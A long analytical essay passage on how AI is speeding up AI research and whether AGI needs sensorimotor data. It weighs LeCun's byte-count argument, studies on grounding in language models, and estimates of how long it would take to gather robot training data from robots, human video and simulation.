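OpenAI's November figures are higher. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. They succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warned that better agents may not explain the whole rise, because researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over.

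One of the three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported the results in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" roughly means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, and it worked entirely alone in none of it. Anthropic drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, but Claude models studied the tasks and rated Claude's share of each, which is a reason to treat the exact percentages with caution.

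AI can do a larger share of research work without speeding up progress to the same degree. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but coding is only part of a researcher's job (Kwa 2026). Kwa calculates that, if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents alone more than double what a researcher gets done. That would not double the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that staff would have to work about five times faster to double the overall pace of AI progress.

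METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. According to Lorica's summary of the findings, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic may now be improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain this, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't easily check it, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

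Cotra (2026) draws the boldest conclusion from METR's work in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If better AI produces still better AI at a growing rate, extrapolating the trend gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive, and few forecasters would plan around it. But even a much weaker acceleration would give robotics an enormous number of skilled researchers before most people expect robotics to be finished.

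### What does not speed up with code

None of these figures covers robotics, which differs from AI research in an important way: how experiments are run. An experiment in AI research is usually a program, so the agent that writes it can run it, read the result and try again within the same data centre. A robotics experiment has to happen in a room, where physical events can't be sped up and a person has to clean up afterwards.

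Suppose researchers want to know whether a new method raises a robot's success at pouring from 90% to 92%. By the usual statistical standards, they need about 3,200 pours with each method to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference. At a minute per pour, including refilling the jug, one robot would need about four and a half days of non-stop work to test both. Even if an AI system designed the new method in a second, the test would still take four and a half days.

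Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer engineering, speeding up one part of a job can save no more than the time that part took. If half the time in a robotics project goes on building and testing hardware, instant thinking and coding would only halve the length of the project. OpenAI expects a similar effect in AI research, where the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

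Erdil argued against a runaway acceleration in software on the grounds that AI research depends on computing power for experiments and real-world data as well as on thinking, so multiplying the thinking alone would soon stop helping. He put the chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold over the following decade, without much more computing power, at about 10%. A doubling at Anthropic is well short of tenfold, but it suggests that shortages of computing power have so far limited progress less than he expected. His argument seems stronger for robots than for software, because a company can rent more computers in an afternoon, while more robots would have to be built.

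However, some physical experiments can be done quickly. A hundred robots could finish those pouring trials in about an hour, so the four and a half days are gathering time, which more machines can shorten. Building the machines also takes time, because factories need tooling and parts, but a company has to do that only once for many experiments. Other waits are serial, so more machines don't shorten them. Engineers can wear out a gripper faster in a test rig to learn whether it would last two years in a kitchen, but only up to a point. If a household robot shuts damp dishes in a cupboard, the mistake may not show until mould appears three weeks later.

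Suppose for a moment that AI speeds up only the research done on computers, by a factor *a*. Write *I* for the invention time and *R* for the time until the rest of AGI is ready, both at today's pace. Then:

Delay = max(0, (I − R)/a + V/(N × s) + S)

Suppose the rest takes 10 years and the invention takes 8, followed by one year of gathering and three of serial time. At the current pace of research, AGI arrives in 12 years and the delay is 2. If AI doubles that pace, AGI arrives in 8 years, but the delay grows to 3 because the rest is ready in 5. At ten times the pace, AGI arrives in 4.8 years and the delay is 3.8. Faster research therefore brings AGI closer but makes the body a bigger obstacle relative to everything else.

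If inventing the method would have taken 20 years instead of 8, faster research shortens the delay from 14 years to 9 at double the pace and to 5 at ten times the pace. In both cases, as research gets faster, the delay approaches four years, the sum of the gathering time and the serial time. The objection is therefore right that AI without a body would bring AGI forward and would shrink a delay caused mainly by not knowing what to do, but this does not mean the delay would disappear.

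But the four years could shrink too, since better research can also reduce how much experience a robot needs. An AI system might design an experiment that settles the pouring question in 300 trials, or predict the mould from what it already knows about damp cupboards. How far this can go is unknown, and the 2026 figures are of little use here because they come from a field where experiments are cheap and quick. Anyone who predicts a delay of decades despite rapidly accelerating research has to name a step that would take decades even if everybody knew how to do it. An upbringing at human speed would be such a step, but gathering data with a large fleet of robots probably wouldn't be.

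## The claim that general intelligence needs sensorimotor data

The data thesis is the easiest of the three to satisfy, because the machine may learn from somebody else's experience. The argument for it has three premises:

1. General intelligence requires knowledge of the physical world that writers leave out, or mention too seldom for a machine to pick it up from text.
2. Recordings of sensing and moving contain that knowledge.
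3. Nothing else that developers can get hold of contains it.

Text leaves out physical details that video records. Hardly any writer has described how fast the water in a glass rises at each angle of the jug, but a video shows the level thirty times a second. The need for sensorimotor data would delay cognitive AGI only if the missing knowledge matters in computer work, which it might. For example, an insurance assessor who never leaves the desk still has to judge whether a leaking dishwasher could have ruined a carpet two rooms away.

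The best-known defender of this view is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He left Meta in November 2025 to start AMI Labs, with the aim of building AI that understands the physical world. "We're never going to get to human-level AI by just training on text," he said in *AI for the Real World*, an interview by an investor in AMI Labs.

### LeCun's byte count

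LeCun supports this with a comparison between what a child has seen and what a language model has read. LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, a set of lecture slides, starts from the 16,000 hours that a child spends awake in its first four years. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres between them, and he assumes that each fibre carries one byte a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 1 byte ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

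At 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 115 terabytes of data. A large language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens at three bytes each, or 90 terabytes, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. So the child has taken in slightly more data than the model.

Eighteen months earlier, in *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) used the same child and nerves but got a very different result, estimating that the child had received about 50 times as much data as the model.

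| | March 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of text | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Text total | 20 terabytes | 90 terabytes |
| Bytes per second in each nerve fibre | 10 | 1 |
| Child's total | 1,150 terabytes | 115 terabytes |
| Child's total ÷ text total | 58 | 1.3 |

The child's data lead over the model shrank partly because models are now trained on more text, but mostly because LeCun cut the assumed data rate of each optic nerve fibre to a tenth of his earlier figure. Other estimates of the optic nerves' total data rate are lower still, at about 1 to 10 megabits a second. At those rates, the child has received between 7 and 72 terabytes, which is less than the model received in training.

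LeCun drew the same conclusion when he estimated that a young child has taken in fifty times as much data as a language model and when he estimated that the amounts were almost equal, so the conclusion can't depend on the size of the difference. His estimates are more useful for showing that a learner can acquire physical knowledge without text. A four-year-old can't read, yet knows that tilted jugs empty and dropped cups fall, and has learned this from an amount of data that would fit on a handful of large hard drives. But LeCun claims that text alone will never be enough, and for that he would need to show that a learner can't get the same knowledge from text.

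### Whether bytes measure what a learner can use

A child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes at LeCun's rate, as many bytes as 16,000 novels, but learns only that the wall hasn't changed.

LeCun accepts that video is redundant but considers this an advantage. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reproduces his reasoning that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. In self-supervised learning, a system learns by predicting a hidden part of its data from the rest. If the hidden half of a picture had nothing to do with the visible half, there would be nothing to learn. LeCun is right that redundancy is necessary, but a learner gets almost nothing from data that is perfectly predictable, like a blank wall, or perfectly unpredictable, like the static on an untuned television. The useful data lies somewhere in between, and a byte count doesn't measure how much of it video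 or text contains.

Blind children are a harder problem for LeCun's count. A reader commenting on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objects that anyone who compares human and machine data should put blind and deafblind people on the same chart. LeCun's answer, quoted in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, is that "for blind children, it's touch". But touch carries much less data than sight. Corniani and Saal (2020), in *Tactile innervation densities across the whole body*, estimated that about 230,000 touch fibres serve the whole skin. At one byte a second each, they would deliver some 13 terabytes in four years, about a ninth of LeCun's figure for sight, and sighted children get those 13 terabytes too. If raw data volume made people intelligent, blind children would be at an enormous disadvantage, and they plainly aren't.

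According to the same comment, a fair comparison would also include the pictures and video that leading models train on, which LeCun's count leaves out.

### What models learn from text alone

The first premise can be tested experimentally. *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, a 2023 review, describes the basic method, which is to compare a model trained only on text with one that links the same words to something such as images, and look for measurable differences. If there are none, there is little reason to think that grounding matters for the question at hand.

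Early results showed that text contains more information about perception than some people had expected. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou and colleagues (2021) placed colour samples in a mathematical space where the distance between two points matches how different the colours look to people. They then checked whether text-only models represent words for similar colours, such as "red" and "orange", with similar lists of numbers. To a significant degree they did, and the match was better for warm colours than for cool ones. The models could learn this from text because people write about red things and orange things in similar ways.

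Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model could map such a structure onto a world. They typed out small grids in which one character stood for an object, gave the model examples of "left", and then tested it on "right", which the examples had not covered. They did the same with colours written as amounts of red, green and blue. Small models failed. The largest, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, could often extend what it had learned to the new words. Its training on text seems to have already captured how the words relate to one another, so it needed only a few examples to link the whole set to positions or colours.

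This result complicates the data thesis. Machines may still need some contact with the world beyond text, but the result suggests that a system that has first read a great deal may need very little, far less than a childhood's worth of video.

The most direct evidence for a gap between language models and people comes from *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu et al., 2025). The researchers asked language models to rate about 4,400 words that people had already rated in two large datasets, one with ratings from 829 people and the other from about 3,500. Some ratings covered features such as how pleasant a word is. Others covered the senses and the body, such as how much people experience pasta by smelling it or by moving the mouth. The models' ratings were closest to people's on features unrelated to the body,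 less close on the senses, and least close on movement. Models that had also trained on images were closer to people on features related to sight.

*Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025), a commentary on the study, treats language models as a tool for separating what people learn from words from what they learn from their senses. That is a sensible use of them, but it is less clear how much the gap between models and people matters for AGI. A model that misjudges how much the mouth has to do with pasta might still write a good recipe or assess a claim against a restaurant. The models in the study were also several generations older than those of late 2026, and the ones trained on images differed from the others in other ways too.

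The gap may also be easy to close. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a later study by Wu and colleagues, who trained models further on some of the human ratings and found that they did substantially better on the rest. Perhaps the models already had most of the information but couldn't express it as ratings, or perhaps the extra training reorganised their information about words. Either way, the improvement came from numbers that people had typed in, not from recordings of hands or mouths moving. This counts against the third premise, that only recordings will do, at least for this rather shallow kind of knowledge.

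Harnad, whose dictionary argument started much of this debate, still holds in *Language writ large* that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding. But he has had to explain why training on text works so well. He suggests that some of the models' apparent understanding comes from constraints built into human language, which show up only when a system learns from language on a huge scale.

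### What people born blind know

People born blind show that a learner can work out a lot about appearance without seeing anything. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people tasks such as ordering animals by size and sorting them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people agreed substantially, though imperfectly, on everything except colour.

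Blind participants' answers suggest that they mostly inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. For example, they gave bats the texture of mammals and the shape of birds. Remembering what others say, as in "elephants are grey", would not easily explain their answers, because blind and sighted participants disagreed most about colour, the feature that the sighted participants found easiest to put into words.

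*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim et al., 2021) reports a similar finding. Blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. Yet both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in colour more often than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. The blind participants understood that a stop sign's colour serves a purpose and a car's usually doesn't. They had learned more from conversation about how colour works than about the colours of particular things.

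A language model's training text, by contrast, mentions yellow bananas thousands of times, so isolated facts of this sort are what it is least likely to lack. The blind participants' results are evidence that a learner can build a working theory of something it has never sensed, largely from other people's talk and its own inferences.

But these people learned about weight, space and liquids by lifting jugs, walking through rooms and feeling water overflow. Their case is strong evidence against the claim that general intelligence needs visual data, but it doesn't show whether text could replace all the senses at once. Touch can give blind people most of the knowledge an assessor needs about a leaking dishwasher.

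### What recordings add

The second premise requires that a machine can extract the knowledge from recordings that someone else made. Vong and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, tested this with 61 hours of video from a head camera that one child wore occasionally between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of the child's waking life. They paired some 600,000 frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly spoken to the child by adults.

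Their network started with no knowledge of language. It turned each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers, and training made the two lists more similar when the frame and utterance had occurred at the same moment and less similar when they hadn't. If adults say "ball" more often when a ball is in view, the word and the sight should end up with similar lists. The researchers then gave the network a word and four frames from the child's own video and had it choose the frame that matched. Across 22 words it was right 61.6% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. On clean photographs of objects it had never seen, it was right about 35% of the time.

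A machine can learn what some words refer to from a very small recording of someone else's life, in this case a child's. But the words were mostly names of visible things, and choosing the picture of a ball takes much less understanding than predicting where the ball will roll. The child also shaped the recording by turning towards whatever was interesting and by prompting adults to talk.

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido et al., 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, tests knowledge of physics more directly. It borrows a method from infant research, which found that babies look longer at impossible events, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen. The researchers showed V-JEPA, a model trained only on video, pairs of clips in which one clip broke a physical law, and measured which clip the model predicted worse. By this measure, V-JEPA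 picked out the impossible clip 98% of the time on one standard set and 62% of the time on a harder one, where chance was 50% on both. A version trained on just a week of video still beat chance. Models that predict video pixel by pixel, and language models of the time that could process video, scored much closer to chance.

This is good evidence that a machine can learn some basic physics from recordings, without touching anything. It is also good evidence that the method matters, because the language models in the comparison were trained on plenty of pictures as well as text and did badly.

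LeCun thinks a machine needs more than watching. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes one system that learns by observing, another that learns by acting, and a third that switches between them. This puts him partly in line with the interaction thesis, but his byte count and his favourite experiments are about watching.

### Why LeCun expects a wait

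If machines lacked only the amount of visual data that a child gets, they could have it today. LeCun notes in his slides that people upload about that much video, 16,000 hours, to YouTube every 30 minutes. At the RAISE conference in July 2026, he again treated the constraint as something other than data, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. In the formula for the time to supply an ingredient, the gathering time, *V*/(*N* × *s*), is then practically zero because people have already gathered the data, so almost all of the delay must come from invention time.

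He thinks researchers have yet to perfect a way of learning from video. Text is easy, he says, because a language model has only perhaps a hundred thousand tokens to choose among at each step. For a small black-and-white picture, 256 pixels on each side with 256 shades of grey, the number of possible versions has more than 150,000 digits. Nobody can list them all, and most of the detail that separates them isn't predictable. He told Gamble to imagine a pen balanced upright on a hand. Anyone can predict that it will fall when the hand lets go, but not in which direction. A system that has to predict every pixel wastes effort on the direction and on much else it can't know.

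His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, of which V-JEPA is an example. It works like this:

1. An encoder turns the video so far, *x*, into a shorter description, *s*ₓ, and turns what comes next, *y*, into another description, *s*ᵧ.
2. A predictor guesses *s*ᵧ from *s*ₓ and, in some versions, from an action *a* that the system might take.
3. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor together to bring the guess closer to *s*ᵧ.

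For the jug, a good description might keep the water level and the jug's angle but drop the glints on the surface. An encoder can make prediction perfect but useless by giving every input the same description. LeCun calls this "collapse" and prevents it by adding terms to the training objective that reward the encoder for keeping as much information about its input as it can.

A system of this kind is a world model if it has learned to predict what will happen next, including the results of an agent's own actions. In an April lecture reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun explained how such a model makes planning possible. The system generates several possible courses of action, predicts the outcome of each, and picks the one that ends nearest its goal.

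Not everyone necessarily has to wait for this. The number of possible paragraphs is astronomical too, and language models handle that by choosing one token at a time. Engineers can cut video into small patches and treat them as tokens. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that people have tried this and that it "doesn't work that well". Yet Google DeepMind's Genie 3 already generates worlds that a user can explore in real time. LeCun objects that video generators can succeed by inventing plausible details. For many purposes that wouldn't matter. If the generated water reaches the carpet when real water would, the assessor doesn't care whether the ripples are right.

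He has also been wrong about what language models could do. Both sets of slides call them "doomed" because of a calculation. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a 10,000-token answer would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. By this calculation, Claude could not have helped write a correct 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and can't be repaired, but a system that can run its proof through a checker can find a bad line and rewrite it. LeCun now says that systems that generate many candidates and select among them are no longer pure language models. That is a fair distinction, but those are the systems developers build.

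In the 2024 slides he listed "Reasoning, planning, math" among the things language models are not good for. In 2026 he told Gamble that he believes in them for mathematics and coding, because reasoning in those fields consists of manipulating symbols. Some researchers see a wider need for physical experience than he does. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) describes a paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who argues that AI systems need to run embodied simulations to build physical intuition before they derive formulas or write code. The proofs of autumn 2026 make that hard to believe about pure mathematics, though it might still be true of some experimental sciences.

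LeCun's remaining examples are mostly physical. He says a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice and a ten-year-old can clear a table without training, but nobody has a car that can drive itself everywhere or a household robot that can clear a table. These examples are much more relevant to AGI that includes physical work than to cognitive AGI.

### The dates LeCun gives

At Davos in January 2025, LeCun predicted that a new paradigm for AI architectures would emerge within three to five years, between 2028 and 2030, according to the World Economic Forum's *Debating technology*. This prediction was about an architecture that might escape the limits of current systems, a step that would come before human-level AI. In LeCun and Manyika, he has "no question" that machines will eventually match people in every domain, but he says that "a few conceptual breakthroughs" have to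 come first and gives no year. He was still making the general case in Seoul in October 2026, when he said that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world, according to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

His claim implies a fairly short delay on his own timetable, even though it sounds like a rejection of the whole field. If he is right about the architecture and its date, and developers need two more years to turn it into a large, finished system, that system will be ready between 2030 and 2032. Someone who expects everything else AGI needs to be ready in 2029 should then expect a delay of one to three years, while someone who expects everything else in 2035 should expect none.

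The timetable could easily slip. LeCun told Gamble that he has worked on learning from video for over 15 years and spent the first ten "essentially failing", because he was predicting pixels. In LeCun and Manyika, he says that an idea can take five to thirty years to change an industry, as happened with deep learning. The forecasting company FutureSearch expects AMI Labs to make its first public release around May 2028, and gives a 15% chance that a world model will beat the leading language models on a real benchmark by 2028. It adds that LeCun has indicated there may be no product for about five years.

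On the other hand, the delay in deep learning came from getting the idea to work and getting others to take it seriously. LeCun recalls that practically every phone was using neural speech recognition within 18 months of the first papers on it. World models already have plenty of attention. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) put AMI's first round at $1.03 billion, and several larger companies are pursuing rival designs. Some people who think new ideas are necessary also don't expect a long wait. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, though not from models built exactly like today's.

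AI is also unusually well placed to shorten the delay that LeCun's version of the data thesis predicts. Nearly all of that delay is the search for a new architecture for video, which researchers design and test mostly by doing mathematics, writing code and running experiments in a data centre. He accepts that language models are good at mathematics and code, and they already do a growing share of the work of running experiments. So language models, which he regards as a dead end, could shorten the search for the architecture that replaces them.

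This depends on video being the right kind of data. His half hour of YouTube contains a lot of visual data but none from touch. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, the models differed most from people on movement, and training on images helped mainly with sight. If general intelligence needs records of what hands feel and how muscles respond, someone will have to collect them, because hardly anyone has uploaded any.

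## How long it would take to gather the data

If general intelligence needs only video, developers already have the data, so gathering it would cause no delay. Records of movement are much scarcer. Potter's *How to Train Your Robot* (2026) explains that each example of robot training data contains camera images, the position of the robot's joints, and how the joints moved next. Training adjusts the model to predict that movement from the images and joint positions. A video of someone pouring water shows the jug tilting, but not the commands that would make a robot's wrist tilt it. The public stock of good text is about 300 trillion tokens, and Potter notes that robotics has nothing comparable.

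### Goldberg's 100,000 years

The best-known measure of the shortage comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. Goldberg's *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025) estimates that a person would take about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large vision-language model, a language model that also takes in pictures. As of August 2025, the largest reported robot dataset held about one year of recordings and had taken a little under a year to collect. At that rate, Goldberg wrote, collecting a robot dataset the size of ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years.

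The first figure is about right. Someone reading 250 words a minute nonstop would need about 86,000 years to read 15 trillion tokens. The second figure was so low because most robot data came from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely. Every robot needs an operator, and eight hours of work produce only eight hours of data, as Goldberg pointed out in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). Potter adds that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and that only a fraction of the data they record is useful.

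Goldberg considers two shortcuts and doubts both. One is to train robots on video. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, much of it showing people cooking or folding laundry. But a robot needs the exact path of each finger in three dimensions, and video has only two. Software can estimate how a hand moves, but he thinks the estimates are too imprecise to train a robot reliably, and he doesn't expect anyone to solve this in the foreseeable future.

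His other doubt is about simulation, which works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips but not for robots that handle things. When a gripper closes on a glass, the result depends on exactly where the edges meet, how far the surfaces give, and how microscopic bumps change the friction. Nobody can measure or model these well. An error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop the glass, so a robot that succeeds in simulation may still fail in a real kitchen.

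He would rather use conventional engineering to build robots that do one job well enough to sell, and collect data while they work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting over 100 million packages. Yet he puts the largest robot dataset at one year, presumably because he doesn't count data from a single job as training for a general-purpose robot. He told UC Berkeley News that robot surgeons and butlers would not arrive within ten years.

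The 100,000 years is an estimate of *V*, the amount of experience required, divided by the number of robots recording in 2025. It would be a forecast only if nobody ever sped up the collecting.

### Paxton's 0.7 years

The roboticist Chris Paxton gets a much shorter time in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* He sets a lower target, the 2 trillion tokens used for Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023. He assumes that a robot records ten useful tokens a second:

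2,000,000,000,000 tokens ÷ 10 per second ÷ 31,557,600 seconds per year ≈ 6,338 years

(Paxton gives 6,377, a slip that makes no difference to the result.) No robot runs day and night and learns something every second, so he multiplies by ten and rounds up generously to 70,000 robot-years. Then he brings the total down again:

70,000 years ÷ 1,000 robots ÷ 10 for simulation ÷ 10 for human video = 0.7 years

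Paxton thinks this would be a billion-dollar project. Dividing by 1,000 robots is reasonable as long as they do different things in different places. The two factors of ten are harder to defend. He took them from papers in which researchers mixed a little robot data with a lot of simulated or human data. The simulation paper used a hundred simulated demonstrations for each real one, and he cut that to ten to be careful. But training on ten hours of video for each hour of robot data doesn't show that the video replaced nine-tenths of the robot data that would otherwise be needed.

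Multiplying the two factors of ten also assumes that robots learn different things from simulation and video, so that each makes the other more useful. Paxton admits this may be false. If the hours only add up, one year of robot data, ten years of simulation and ten years of video amount to 21 years of data, not 100.

Even 21 may be too high, because an hour of video may be worth less than an hour of robot data. *HumanNet* (Deng and Zhou, 2026) trained one model on 1,000 hours of first-person video and another on 100 hours of robot data, then gave both the same further training. The video model did as well or slightly better on held-out examples. By that measure, an hour of video is worth about a tenth of an hour of robot data, so ten years of video add only one robot-year. The second-to-last row of the table assumes the same ratio for simulation.

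| How the savings combine | Value of each robot-year | Time with 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| They multiply, as Paxton assumes | 100 years | 0.7 years |
| They add, and every hour counts in full | 21 years | 3.3 years |
| They add, and simulated and video hours count a tenth | 3 years | 23 years |
| Simulation and video don't help | 1 year | 70 years |

How much robot data a minute of human data can replace varies by task, though. *HumanEgo* (2026) describes a robot that learned to serve bread from 30 minutes of recordings of people and succeeded 95% of the time. The same system succeeded only 65% of the time when it learned from 30 minutes of teleoperation instead. The human data was more useful here because people move more smoothly than a remotely steered robot and spend less time idle.

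A bigger fleet would shorten all four times in the table further. With 10,000 robots, the 23 years would fall to 2.3. People with cameras are even cheaper than robots, and a project could collect more than ten hours of their video for each robot hour.

### What simulation can replace

Where simulation works, it nearly eliminates the time needed to gather data. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the robot maker Figure teaches its humanoids to walk by having a virtual copy try millions of times, which provides years of practice in a few hours. Another company, Skild, trained a model for the equivalent of 1,000 years in a simulator. The model could still control a four-legged robot after engineers sawed the robot's legs in half.

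Hammering a nail is much harder to learn this way. Trial and error needs an occasional success, and a virtual robot that moves at random may make millions of attempts without one. When researchers tried it in 2017, the robot didn't learn the task if it was rewarded only for finishing. It took 50 hours of training to learn when they rewarded each small step, and adding 25 human demonstrations cut this to about six hours. Without the demonstrations, the robot also learned an awkward grip that probably wouldn't work on a real hammer, partly because the simulator couldn't reproduce friction properly. Roboticists call such differences between simulation and reality the sim-to-real gap.

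A team at the Allen Institute for AI tried to close the gap between simulation and reality by varying the simulations. They generated 5,704 hours of simulated handling in 94,200 virtual settings, hoping that reality would be just one more variation. Their model could then control a real robot well enough to put an apple on a plate. They did not attempt cloth, food or tasks that depend on how liquids flow, which they called open challenges, so their result doesn't show that simulation can yet teach a robot to pour from a jug.

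Most of the experts Understanding AI spoke to were pessimistic about using simulation to teach robots to handle objects. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, is more hopeful. He expects robots to develop as language models did, first by imitating a huge number of recordings and then by trial and error in simulation. That order would help with the hammering problem, because a robot that had already imitated people would sometimes hit the nail.

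Some evidence already suggests that a model trained on real recordings can use a simulator afterwards. The model in Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* had never trained on simulated data, but it could carry out a task with a real robot after seeing one demonstration recorded in a simulator.

### How much data there is now

The researcher Karl Pertsch recalls in IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* that the largest robot datasets in research held a few tens of hours of data around 2023. He and others then pooled data from many laboratories into Open X-Embodiment, a collection that reached about 2,000 hours within months.

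Three months after Goldberg's article, Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported a big jump, to 270,000 hours of recordings, or about 31 years. The company was adding over 10,000 hours a week. It gathered this much by recording people instead of robots. In April 2026 the company explained that its base models train only on data from cheap devices that people wear as they work.

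Others have done much the same. Xiaomi (2026) used 100,000 hours of recordings made with handheld grippers, which need no robot, and added data from real robots later. Deng and Zhou assembled their million hours largely from internet video and used software to estimate how the people in it moved. NVIDIA's collection pairs first-person video with continuous tracking of the head and hands (O’Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). NVIDIA has released a tenth of it.

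| Date | Dataset | Who or what moves in it | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Open X-Embodiment | Robots | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| November 2025 | Generalist AI | People | 270,000 | 31 |
| April 2026 | Generalist AI | People | over 500,000 | 57 |
| May 2026 | Deng and Zhou | People | 1,000,000 | 114 |
| July 2026 | Xiaomi | People with handheld grippers | 100,000 | 11 |
| July 2026 | Xiaomi | Robots in homes | 7,200 | 0.8 |
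| September 2026 | ABC-130K, the largest open robot dataset | Robots | 3,500 | 0.4 |
| November 2026 | NVIDIA | People | 1,000,000 | 114 |

Private collections of robot data may be larger than these. For example, *Expanding Our Data Engine for Physical AI* (Levin, 2025) reports that the data company Scale AI had completed over 100,000 hours of data production by September 2025, though that total combines data from robots and people. Since then, the growth has clearly been in recordings of people. Paxton (2026), in *Ep#102*, now favours them too, because they are cheap and varied and, unlike simulations, their physics is always correct.

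So the delay depends partly on whether recordings of people can do the work of robot commands. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, tested this at NVIDIA with 20,854 hours of first-person video:

1. Software estimated the position of 21 points on each hand in the video and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom. The model learned to predict these angles and the movement of the wrist.
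2. The model then trained on 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tasks at matching tables, with cameras in the same positions.
3. Finally, it trained on between 20 and 100 robot demonstrations of each task in the test, such as unscrewing a bottle cap or moving liquid between tubes with a syringe.

Average success was 54% higher than for a model that skipped the first two steps. The estimated hand positions were as noisy as Goldberg had feared, but there were so many that the model learned from them anyway. Generalist AI's April model needed only about an hour of robot data for each of several simple tasks, including folding boxes and packing phones. It succeeded 99% of the time on average, compared with 19% for a model trained without the recordings of people.

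These results weaken Goldberg's objection to video, at least for video shot from the worker's own viewpoint, but they don't remove it entirely. O'Shei notes that such recordings don't capture touch or the forces at the joints, so they show a hand closing on a glass but not how hard it squeezes.

### From 31 years to 100,000

Generalist AI's 31 years of data would have to grow about 3,200-fold, or 11.7 doublings, to reach Goldberg's 100,000 years. Counting from November 2025, that would take about 12 years at one doubling a year, until the middle of 2037, or about six years at two doublings a year, until the autumn of 2031.

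The evidence so far fits the faster rate. Generalist AI's collection almost doubled in five months. NVIDIA's 114 years of data came 12 months after Generalist AI's 31 years, which is nearly two doublings, although the two companies don't record exactly the same thing. Potter reports that the datasets for language models have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. But those developers mostly collected text that already existed, whereas somebody has to perform the movements for every new hour of movement data. If Generalist AI had kept adding 10,000 hours a week, it would have needed about 1,700 years.

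The last doubling is the hardest, because it requires 50,000 years of recordings in six months. About 420,000 people recording for 40 hours a week could do it. The Chinese retailer JD.com has announced a plan that may involve even more people. According to *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), it wants to collect 10 million hours of recordings, or about 1,100 years, within two years of April 2026, and may recruit up to 600,000 people. With that many people, each would need to record for only about 17 hours. If they all recorded for 40 hours a week, they would produce 100,000 years of data in less than nine months.

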